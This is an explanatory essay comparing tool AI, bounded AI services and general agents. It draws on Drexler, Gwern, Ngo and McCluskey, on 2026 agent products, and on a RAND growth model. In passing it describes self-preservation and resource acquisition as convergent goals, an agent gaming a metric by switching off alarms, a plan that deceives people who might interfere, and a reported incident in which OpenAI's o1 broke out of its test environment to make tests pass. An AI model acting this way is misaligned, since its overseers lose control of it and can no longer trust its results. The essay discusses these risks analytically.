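# Why frontier AI developers build general agents rather than safer AI services

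## What is the difference between a general agent and an AI service?

A general agent is an AI system that pursues broad goals across many domains over long periods, choosing its own steps. An example would be a program that ran a company's legal affairs for years and chose which contracts to sign. An AI service performs a bounded task, such as translating a contract, with bounded time and resources. It can work alone or in combination with other services. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), can use much the same technology to build either one, as well as many designs in between.

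The distinction matters mostly because of an argument about risk. Since at least 2012, some writers have argued that the worst outcomes people fear from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it, come mainly from agents with open-ended goals, and that developers could get much of the benefit from safer systems. Others reply that companies will build the agents anyway, because agents earn more or because a rival will otherwise build them first. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "agent" can now mean anything from a telephone support line to a hypothetical machine that runs a corporation.

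### Three properties that come in degrees

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents more narrowly, as systems that can perform complex, goal-directed action across multiple domains with limited external control. They grade agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the environment), goal complexity and generality.

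Three properties are most useful for comparing agents with services. The first is the breadth of the system's goals, which is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call generality. The second is the length of its time horizon. They include this in goal complexity, which *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) describes as the ability to break objectives into subgoals and to plan and adapt over long periods. The third is autonomy, or freedom to act without approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their autonomy scale from the car industry's six levels of driving automation. At the lowest level of their scale, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as continuous, and as dependent on both how the system works and where people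 deploy it.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A driverless taxi makes thousands of decisions that nobody approves, but its goal is only to complete one trip, and it plans no further ahead than the end of that trip. An advisory program might plan a firm's next decade but take no action until a director approves it.

The job of maintaining an insurer's large, ageing claims software can show the whole range. Someone has to notice faults, decide which to fix first, write, test and release the fixes, and keep doing this as the outside software the system depends on changes.

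### The tool

Tool AI informs or assists people and leaves the decisions and actions to them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in 2012 while criticizing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. His example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

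Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including A, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well. The agent executes A. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from executing in practically all modern software, and so could choose which of the two to build. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. He argued that an AGI in tool mode would be far safer because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximize anything in the world, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive the user.

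At the insurer, a tool reads the code and error logs and gives the engineers a ranked list of faults each morning, with a suggested patch and its likely side effects for each. The engineers choose what to fix, edit the patch, test it and release it. The tool may still rank an important fault too low. A serious security hole may stay open all weekend because nobody is at work to read the list. And an engineer who has approved two hundred good patches may approve the next one without reading it, so human approval no longer guards against a bad patch.

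Commenters on the repost objected that tools convert easily into agents. Karnofsky himself had suggested that, for data collection only, people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. If the insurer's engineers likewise let routine patches go out unreviewed, they would no longer have a pure tool.

### The set of services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the distinction differently. He accepted AI systems that act, provided that the task has an end. His book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes this model, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In it, a service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. Services typically deliver results of bounded scope, using bounded resources and time. Large services use smaller ones, and some services only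 coordinate others.

Drexler's favourite example of a superintelligent system that is not an agent is a translation system, which he described in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk with the same title as the later book-length report. The system would translate better if it knew more about chemistry, history and human motives, up to a superhuman level. But its job would still end once it had taken in text and produced a translation.

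The more ambitious claim is that the services are "comprehensive", meaning that they include the service of developing new ones. When a client needs something that no existing system does, development services interpret the request, suggest a design, and then build, test and monitor the new system. The pool of services as a whole is then generally intelligent, though no single system in it has to be. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) compares this to physical machines. A human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Similarly, Alexander writes, a service that ran presidential campaigns could not design a rocket.

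In CAIS, agents are one class of product, and progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler argues that AI improves through research and development, which consists of many loosely connected technical tasks, such as designing networks, developing training algorithms and building benchmarks. None of these tasks requires universal competence, so automating them one by one would speed up progress without a self-improving agent. Drexler was arguing against an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, in which a machine smart enough to design better machines sets off an "intelligence explosion". Many later writers imagined this as one agent rewriting itself. Drexler concludes that general agents would add no compelling value, a claim that other writers dispute.

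The same insurer could use AI services instead. A monitoring service watches the logs and opens a ticket when errors rise. A patch-writing service receives one ticket, a copy of the code and an hour of computing time, returns a patch and stops. A reviewing service from a different supplier looks for faults in the patch, and a testing service runs it. A release service then sends the patch to one percent of users and reverses the change if errors rise. Managers set the priorities and the budget, and an engineer approves anything that touches payments.

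No single service is responsible for keeping the software healthy. That goal stays with the people who connected the services, and the typical failures come from how they did so. Records may slowly degrade without triggering an alarm because nobody assigned that problem to any service. Two patches may each pass review but break the system when combined. The reviewer may share a blind spot with the patch writer, which makes the review less reliable than it seems. Drexler also warned that plentiful AI services could empower criminals, feed addictive applications and make dangerous agents easier to build.

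### The general agent

The insurer gives a general agent a single instruction, to keep the claims system reliable and reduce its cost. It also gives the agent administrator access and a budget, and sets no end date. The agent works out which faults matter, rewrites modules, rents servers, replaces a supplier, starts helper programs and releases changes overnight, while managers read a monthly summary.

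| Decision | Tool | Set of services | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fault comes first | Engineer, from a ranked list | Managers, through standing priorities | Agent |
| How to fix it | Engineer, with a suggested patch | Patch-writing service, one ticket at a time | Agent |
| Whether the fix goes live | Engineer | Release service; an engineer for payments | Agent |
| Whether to seek more money, access or work | Managers | Managers | Agent, until someone intervenes |

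A general agent can go wrong in some of the same ways as a badly supervised employee. A poor decision in January can affect months of later work before anyone checks it. If managers measure reliability by counting alarms, the agent can improve its score by switching alarms off.

The deeper worry is that a capable system planning toward a wide-reaching aim with no end date has reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, although nobody asked for either. More money, computing power and access would help it achieve almost any such aim, and so would continuing to run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument widely known, calls these subgoals convergent instrumental goals. In the insurer's case, spare passwords and a backup copy of the agent on an outside server would both serve reliability, and a manager's plan to switch the agent off would look like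 a threat to reliability.

Drexler accepts the reasoning for goals of indefinite scope but denies that it extends to bounded tasks. A service with one hour to write a patch for one ticket gains nothing by hoarding servers, because the hoarding would use up the hour. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop, lists resources and autonomy as the AGI agent's default goals and task completion as the service's. On the same slide, Drexler says that stronger optimization makes the agent more powerful and general, and makes the service more effective and focused. The argument is about which plans would work, so it does not establish that a particular agent will grab resources. How far real systems follow it is an empirical question.

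### What companies sell as agents

In marketing, an "agent" is roughly any AI product that carries out several steps using other software, without a person prompting each one. In its review of 2025 for developers, OpenAI said that teams had moved that year from prompting step by step to delegating work. Drexler uses the word differently. Asked in the 2018 talk when a service becomes an agent, he said that no sharp definition exists, and that he would use the word for anything best thought of as planning toward goals and interacting with the world. By that definition, self-driving cars are both agents and services. "Agents are great," he told another questioner. "The question is what kind and for what scope." He thought AGI agents, with open-ended goals and the capacity to transform themselves, were needlessly risky.

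A coding agent that takes one bug, works on it in a separate copy of the code and returns a patch is a service in Drexler's sense, even if it is called an agent. A longer task doesn't by itself change that, because even a four-hour task is bounded if its result is defined. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, though they fail about three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models). The same coding agent becomes more like a general agent when its owner tells it to look after the whole codebase indefinitely and find its own work.

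Presence, an agent product that OpenAI (2026) introduced in July for large companies, is closer to an AI service than to a general agent. Each deployment starts with one job, such as resolving billing problems, and the agent gets only the knowledge and system access that the job requires. The customer sets the rules on what it may do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over. Within those limits it has considerable freedom, and it resolves 75% of incoming issues on OpenAI's own telephone support line without human help, but its goals are narrow and a call lasts minutes.

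Dots, which OpenAI launched on September 29, 2026, are much closer to general agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described them as "built to handle really anything you can think of", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (2026). Their scope is wide because each one has its own cloud computer and browser and connects to more than 4,000 apps. Their time horizon is open-ended because they keep working toward the user's goals after the user has left. They also find work for themselves, as in the insurer's maintenance job but on a smaller scale. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that when a bug appears in its internal Slack channels, dots start investigating immediately.

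OpenAI limits what dots can do on their own. They use read-only tools for unprompted background research and ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's consent. A dot is therefore close to a general agent in breadth and horizon, but closer to a tool in its freedom to take consequential actions. This freedom is probably the easiest of the three properties to change, since a developer can relax an approval rule without training a new model. Meta's Muse, which International Business Times called the dominant product in the field that September, competes for the same role. An analyst at the bank JPMorgan saw potential for it to bring "an extremely capable personal agent to billions of users".

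### Who makes the choice

Only a few companies can decide how far along this scale the most capable systems go, because few can afford the computing power, data and staff that a frontier model requires. Running the products is also expensive. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Altman gave dots' heavy use of computing power as one reason OpenAI first limited them to Pro subscribers. The company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2, after efficiency improvements. Other firms build their own agents from components that developers sell, but they have to use models trained by others, on terms they didn't set.

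By 2012, Karnofsky had already heard the objection that his proposal would fail because people would build agents to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He did not deny that this could happen. He answered that a programmer who did so would be setting aside conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

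## Would general agents outperform services at the same work?

By 2012, Karnofsky had heard the objection that teams would build agents to outrace one another. This objection depends on agents having a competitive advantage. If services can do the same work equally well at a similar cost, a developer gives up little by building them, and a rival gains little by building an agent instead. Drexler thinks this is roughly the case. His critics think agents have an advantage but disagree about its source, and some of their arguments apply only to tools that wait for human approval.

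### Drexler's case for services

Drexler disputes the two reasons people usually give for thinking general agents are unavoidable. One is that AI that improves AI will turn into an agent almost by itself, and the other is that agents will be too valuable for anyone to resist building. He argues that the technology for a self-improving agent would have to include ways of designing, training and testing new AI capabilities, since self-improvement consists of these tasks. A developer could use that technology directly, as a service that builds other services, and order a system for designing spacecraft one month and one for caring for patients the next. Building the same technology into an agent would add nothing that a customer wants to buy. Drexler expects scientific curiosity and old ambitions to draw some people to agents anyway, but says the stronger forces, such as military and economic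 competition, "do not in themselves call for such agents".

Drexler intends the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services to cover as much as the "general" in artificial general intelligence, so by definition no agent can offer a service outside his model. A critic has to argue instead that the model is unworkable, or that it would do some jobs slowly, expensively or badly.

Drexler thinks a general agent would be more expensive to build than separate services because it is more complicated. It needs the equivalent of every service, plus a way to coordinate them, and all of this has to serve the goals of one system. Developers who keep the services separate can test each one alone, reuse the ones that work and have competing versions look for each other's faults. He also doubted that end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system at once to improve its final result, could ever cover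 every task. It was hard to see what single training objective could teach a system to hold a conversation, steer a vehicle and do AI research, when researchers in 2017 still had trouble transferring skills between similar video games.

He made a related point about learning on the job, which people often imagine an agent doing. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with a fleet that pools its experience. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and the manufacturer can test the improved software before any car uses it.

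Services that can build anything can also build a general agent, and Drexler thought people would probably do so "unless actively prevented". He denied only that they would have a compelling practical reason to.

### The price of keeping a human in the loop

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, written mainly in answer to Karnofsky, starts from the fact that people are slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If people account for a fraction *h* of the total time, even infinitely fast software cannot speed up the whole by more than a factor of 1/*h*. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half of the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast, and that limit would ruin it.

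The same arithmetic applies to the insurer's claims software, where the pressure to drop human approval grows as the service gets faster. Suppose the service needs an hour to write a patch and an engineer needs six minutes to approve it. Dropping the approval saves about 9% of the time, which hardly seems worth the risk. Once the service can write the patch in one minute, keeping the approval makes the process take seven times as long, even though the engineer is no worse at the job than before.

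People can also make the results worse. Gwern's evidence is "advanced chess", in which players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players no longer had to be grandmasters. They left most of the play to the programs and chose among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Players now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

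Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the *AI 2027* forecasting project, generalized the point in a series of posts on agency. Once developers can make human-level agents, he argued, those agents will beat the combinations of humans and tools that exist at the time in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. He credited Gwern's essay with shaping his view more than anything else had. Others were less sure. Kokotajlo noted that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that agents would not be powerful enough, relative to other systems, for anyone to have a strong incentive to build them. (The research organization RAND has modelled the economic difference between a world of assistive tools and a world of autonomous agents.)

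Investor Peter McCluskey replied to Gwern in the blog post *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022). He accepts that humans are too slow to approve trades, but denies that a fast trading program needs broad goals. People and AI could do all the learning and settle the strategy together before the program starts trading. The program could respond only to patterns in numbers, with no goals concerning what the numbers stand for, or its goals could extend only to the next number it outputs. A separate process could improve it between versions. McCluskey expects that these designs would usually earn as much as a program told to maximize long-term returns.

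McCluskey also objected to Gwern's remark that investors want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than advice. He wrote that a human-level AI choosing the pump would probably fail to distinguish one that breaks down gracefully from one that blows up like Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. He admitted that he might well have chosen a dangerous pump himself when he was less experienced.

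McCluskey found chess harder to reconcile with Drexler's model. Human-computer teams fit the model fairly well for about a decade, but then the human became mostly a liability. He took this as evidence that services under human direction are a stopgap, though one that may buy time. He expected the same where people stay involved for safety, because they would make enough mistakes to create pressure to replace them with an AI that seemed trustworthy.

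The argument from speed is convincing against tool AI but applies much less to services. A trading program that acts in a microsecond and a patch-writing service that releases its own patches also have no human in the loop, but their goals are narrow and their jobs end. McCluskey noticed that Gwern calls a system an agent if it acts, whereas Drexler is concerned with how broad its goals are and how far ahead they reach. Kokotajlo's claim is limited in the same way because it compares agents with people using tools. Neither Gwern's nor Kokotajlo's argument about speed gives a reason to think that one system with a broad goal would outperform many fast systems with narrow ones.

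### Learning by acting

Gwern's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent. An AI that can take actions can use them to improve its own learning and thinking, for instance by choosing which examples to study, deciding how long to work on a hard problem, looking things up, or searching for a better design for itself.

Choosing which examples to learn from can greatly reduce the number needed, even in simple cases. Suppose a program must find the point on a line where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". If it learns from random examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to reduce its error to ε. If it can choose the examples, it can keep testing the middle of the remaining interval, and it needs only on the order of log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that means about ten examples instead of about a thousand.

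The case for agents is stronger for longer tasks. A program that learned to grip objects from a record of random arm movements would probably never see a successful grip, because a grip takes a long series of precise movements. It would eventually succeed if it could try its best guess, see what happens and try again. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It rose from professional to superhuman level only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from the records.

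Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. He adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time for its exploration to pay off. The proof has the same weakness as Drexler's argument from the word "comprehensive". Each writer defines his preferred system so that it includes the other's, so neither argument shows which is better for a given amount of money and computing power.

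Much of what Gwern lists also needs very little agency in Drexler's sense. A program that picks its next training image or tunes its own learning rate has a small goal and finishes quickly, so Drexler would call it one more development service. The robot arm and AlphaGo are harder to dismiss, because if a system can learn a long task only by attempting it many times, a developer who wants long tasks done has to train something that acts over a long period, whatever the product is called.

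Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, questioned how much of a system's intelligence comes from acting. The systems behind the early ChatGPT were first trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and he estimated that this stage used 99.9% of the computation. He called the predictor an "intelligence forklift", to which developers add a light adapter that turns it into a chatbot or a stock trader. Training on that scale takes trillions of small adjustments, and a system that had to act in the world and wait for a reward before each one would never finish. Barak argued that the intelligent part of the system, which uses most of the computation, need not be an agent. He did not deny that agents are useful, or claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

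This account describes well how developers built the models of 2022 and 2023, but a component's share of the computation doesn't measure its usefulness. An adapter that uses a thousandth of the total may be what allows a system to carry out a repair rather than only describe it. Gwern had also noticed that prediction and agency are hard to separate cleanly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned only to predict text, yet it could play the part of an agent well because so much of that text came from people pursuing goals.

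### Work that resists division

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, responded to it in a 2019 blog post, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he had doubts about what would come next. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

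Ngo's example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how to divide this work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. He accepted that a system could have modules, as the human brain does, but objected to requiring that people choose them, or at least understand what each one does and how it communicates with the others. End-to-end training was already beating hand-designed structures on fairly simple tasks, because people do not know what the best structures are. A developer who insisted on understandable modules would fall behind one who let training determine them.

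Ngo also expected efficiency to favor general agents. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read closely, plan and reason about other people, building those abilities once takes less work than building them separately for each service. Developers save even more work if the resulting system can pick up new tasks quickly without retraining, and such a system looks much like an AGI.

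Something also has to direct the services. Combining them for an unfamiliar job takes a broad understanding of the world, and carrying out a complicated plan may take months of monitoring. A service trained to do this could turn out to be a general agent that uses the other services as tools. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to divide the directing service into bounded services too, which would return them to their disagreement about how competitive divided systems are.

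McCluskey's post illustrates a human version of this problem with an imaginary company, Peter's Paleo Pizza. The owner begins alone, then hires cooks who must follow his recipe exactly. He can control every policy until he has a few hundred employees, when doing so takes most of his attention. With thousands, he has to let people make their own decisions about hiring, or about how to balance taste against health, and the company starts to behave a little like an agent. He can still keep it from becoming something worse by limiting how much it spends on long-term development. But an owner who wants a business empire stops managing and becomes an investor, rewarding whichever companies promise the most future profit without looking closely at how they plan to earn it. McCluskey concedes that this clearly breaks the limits Drexler wants for safe services.

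The pizza company analogy may not fully apply to AI, because companies have had to delegate to people, who are costly to supervise, and software could make supervision cheaper. McCluskey pointed out that people can more easily debug and build on a service they understand, which sometimes helps it compete, and that AI can help people understand more. But he was "unwilling to bet" that this would be enough to keep services under human control competitive.

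Ngo had made the same point using the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's advice. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may give its AI an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. One reply was that a human executive who only checks the AI's proposals would slow the company down very little, since the AI does most of the thinking. Ngo answered that this person would be like a board of directors, because the AI would be running the company while the person stood ready to stop it.

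### Which would come first

Drexler hoped that highly capable services would arrive before equally capable agents, and that people could use the services to prepare defences. In 2019, a commenter on AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report asked what would delay the agents. The commenter argued that anyone with a planning service and a service for carrying out plans could combine them, add an internet connection and have something close to an agent the same day.

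A defender of Drexler's model replied that both parts would still be bounded, since the planner would stop after an hour of thinking and the other service would stop after carrying out the next step. The objector asked what would happen if someone told the planner to cure cancer. A plan that took one hour to write could still involve deceiving anybody who might interfere. The defender conceded this, but argued that the danger would then be in a written plan, where people could find it, instead of inside the system. (Drexler himself expected people to break a goal like "cure cancer" into much narrower tasks.) But the objector was already assuming a hurried developer who had stopped asking for plans that humans could read.

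The defender also thought that planning over very long periods would need a conceptual breakthrough, because 2019 methods produced only systems that planned a short way ahead. When asked why that breakthrough should come later than the ones needed for comprehensive services, the defender had an intuition but could not really explain it.

McCluskey forecast a delay of "anywhere from months to a decade" between human-level services and human-level AI with broad goals. His forecast rests on mildly optimistic assumptions about how responsible the leading developers would be, so in his view the gap depends partly on their choices. A decade would give governments time to pass laws and companies time to build defences, whereas a few months might not be enough to finish testing.

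### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Language models had weakened Drexler's technical argument before 2025, as he acknowledged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a 2023 review of his own report. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He wrote that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his claim that an agent would be more complicated to build, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. Ngo's expectation that developers would build shared abilities once and reuse them has held up well.

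Drexler was more accurate about products. A general model is an excellent starting point for a narrow service because a developer can specialize it with some further training or just with instructions. OpenAI sells its customer-support agent, Presence, as such a service. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with predicting, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services rather than one inscrutable agent.

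Drexler goes further in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective in his newsletter AI Prospects. He writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows organize task-focused behaviour instead of the autonomous pursuit of goals. He cites a February 2024 post by Berkeley researchers, which is too early to cover the agent products of the following two years. Having many components also doesn't make a system a set of services. OpenAI's dots work through many apps, yet they are close to general agents in breadth and horizon.

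The shared model also weakens an advantage Drexler claimed for services. He wanted independent systems to check one another, but copies of one model have learned from the same data and are more likely to share blind spots. Drexler answers that developers can make copies differ through training and prompting. Using a second supplier, as the insurer did for its reviewing service, also helps, though there are few frontier developers to choose from.

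Gwern's prediction about learning by acting has held up best in programming. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* describes three stages. Models first generated code, then reasoned about the code to improve it, and now an agent directs a model to write code, checks whether it works and tries again if it doesn't, all without the user. Gwern thought tools would lack this loop of trial and correction. Developers have also moved a much larger share of training into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, the stage of next-word prediction that Barak had put at 99.9% of the computation. Pretraining is still the foundation, but Barak's figure no longer describes every leading model.

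The gains are clearest where a computer can check the result, as Stratechery notes about coding. They don't settle the dispute with Drexler, because the agent usually stops when its code passes the tests, so the task is still bounded.

An incident involving OpenAI's o1 model may be evidence that a bounded task does not guarantee modest behaviour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It concludes that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its makers want a docile tool. One incident can't establish such a general tendency, but o1 had a limited task and still took access that nobody had meant to give it, because the access helped with that task. Drexler's argument that bounded systems have no use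 for extra resources is strongest for resources that help only after the deadline, and this access helped before it.

Teams of agents come closest to a direct test of whether work can be divided. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans an investigation and has several other agents search parts of it at the same time. On an internal test, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent running the same model as the leader. Drexler would expect such a gain from delegation. But teams used about fifteen times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found that token use explained much of the difference in performance on a related test. Some of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens.

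Anthropic also found that teams of agents suited research better than most programming, where the parts depend on one another and the agents need to share the same context. Ngo's point about his essay applies in this commercial setting too. The design also fits his suspicion about the director, since the lead agent has to understand the whole job to divide it. But the lead agent's job was bounded, because it ended with a report.

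McCluskey correctly forecast that bounded products would come first, though products with broader goals have followed quickly. OpenAI introduced Presence before dots, although neither product matches a person at everything. If human-level agents with broad goals come soon, the delay will be at the short end of McCluskey's range. His forecast would still count as correct, since he ruled out little except no delay or a delay of more than a decade.

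Dots also suggest a source of value that Drexler's argument leaves out, because he assumed that customers know which service to ask for. According to Stratechery, coding agents now check their own work, and the one main flaw left from the original ChatGPT is that people have to work out what to use AI for. A general agent can look for useful work by itself. A set of services could include one that suggests tasks, but somebody would still have to spend time reading the suggestions and choosing, and Gwern's argument began with this demand on people's time.

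Kokotajlo's claim about every important competition is still untested because it concerns agents that match people in all areas. Drexler's central comparison, between general agents and services, is also untested. The coding results compare agents with models that only write, and Anthropic's result compares a team with one of its members. A fair trial would give a job such as the insurer's claims software to a general agent and to a set of services for a year. Both would be built on the same model and have equal budgets for computing and engineers' time. The trial would have to count the faults each let through and the hours people spent directing the work, as well as the patches released. It would also have to run long enough to show whether the agent's early decisions helped or caused problems.

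## What does a developer stand to gain from building agents?

Companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars without waiting for such a trial, so they must expect a large return. General agents could make the whole economy grow faster, but most of that gain would go to other people. The developer's own return has to come from selling agents or using them to speed up its research.

### Growth in the whole economy

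*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) presents the RAND model of two imaginary economies that are identical in 2025. In Tool World, AI assists people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can run as many copies as their computers allow.

In both economies, annual output *Y* depends on physical capital *K* (such as machines and buildings), the level of technology *A* and the amount of labour *L*:

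*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

In Tool World, *L* is the number of human workers, which grows by 0.7% a year at first and by 0.5% in 2045. In Agent World, *L* also includes AI agents, each counted as between one and ten people. With the exponent, doubling *L* raises output by about 57%, even if the number of machines stays the same.

In Sytsma's model, the number of agents depends on how much hardware the economy buys. In each run, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on computers, between 0.3% and 10%, while the price of computing falls by 15% a year. The model uses a conversion factor to calculate the number of agents from the stock of computers. Starting in a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, this factor rises as hardware gets cheaper, to represent agents helping to make more agents.

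AI also affects research, and *A* rises only when researchers find new ideas. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. AI tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but Tool World's researchers still come from a slowly growing human population. Agent World can add AI researchers, each as productive as 1 to 20 human researchers. It also has a feedback loop that Tool World lacks, in which extra output buys more computers, which run more agents, which produce more output and more ideas.

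Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, with a different random combination of the uncertain values each time.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 its output is, on average, about 3.6 times Tool World's. That average is much higher because of a few runs in which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer. The median gap is a better guide to a typical run. Compounded over twenty years, it would make Agent World about 1.7 times as large as Tool World, which would still be a very large gain.

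The conversion factor affects the results more than any other uncertain value, and it is close to a guess. Sytsma varies it a thousandfold, from 100 to 100,000 petaFLOP-days of computing per agent. (A petaFLOP-day is a day of computing at 10^15 calculations a second.) The low end is close to what the human brain would use in a year of work, at his estimate of its computing speed. At the high end, an agent is about a thousand times less efficient than the brain.

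Tool World comes out ahead in about 2% of runs, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes these cases to inefficient agents and too little hardware, but his equations suggest that they are also partly an artifact of the model. In production, agents can only add to the workforce, so Agent World can fall behind only in research. The research formula gives Agent World's human researchers none of the AI assistance they have in Tool World, whereas a real economy with disappointing agents would presumably keep using AI tools.

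In the model, growth barely improves when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but the advantage reaches at least 25 percentage points a year by 2045 when they make up 90% or more. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But the runs with 90% agents are also the ones in which the hardware could run many capable agents, so they don't show that an economy with worse agents would gain as much by using them for 90% of its research.

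Sytsma discounts future output by 8% a year and calculates how large a safety benefit Tool World would need to make up for its lower output. The benefit would have to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP for a planner who hardly minds risk, and 1.2 times for a very cautious one. The cautious planner requires less because they give more weight to the worst runs, where agents add little. Each figure is a single total for the two decades. If the growth advantage continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

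Sytsma calls the threshold through 2045 relatively modest, since preventing human extinction could plausibly be worth far more. He also finds a strong reason to hurry, because in the median case a takeoff one year earlier is worth about 60% of GDP, or roughly $1.4 trillion for each month gained in the United States.

These estimates cover only benefits. Sytsma assumes that the problems of controlling agents are already solved and that no agent causes large-scale harm. He also assumes that displaced workers move smoothly into other activities, and he sets no explicit limit on electricity. The model contains no rival countries or companies.

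The size of the gap also depends largely on how Sytsma defines Tool World. He himself says Agent World's advantage is unsurprising, because human population limits growth in Tool World. Twenty years of AI tools add only 3% to output there. If tools were much more useful than that, the case for agents would be weaker, even if agents were as good as he assumes.

The model is hard to apply to the dispute between Drexler and his critics because it has no case between tools and agents. Sytsma describes Tool World as having narrow, specialized systems, which sound like Drexler's services. But a service that writes, tests and releases patches without a person is doing a worker's job. It would belong in *L* with the agents, because the equations don't require a worker to have broad goals or a long time horizon. The gap of 3.8 points is therefore an estimate of what society would lose by keeping people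 involved in all work. It is little help in estimating the loss from choosing autonomous services over general agents.

### Revenue from agent products

A developer would collect only a small part of any such growth. It can't charge customers more than an agent is worth to them, and it usually has to charge less. Todd (2026) argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that fierce competition from open-source models is likely to keep the price of AI below its value.

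Even so, revenue has grown quickly. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year.

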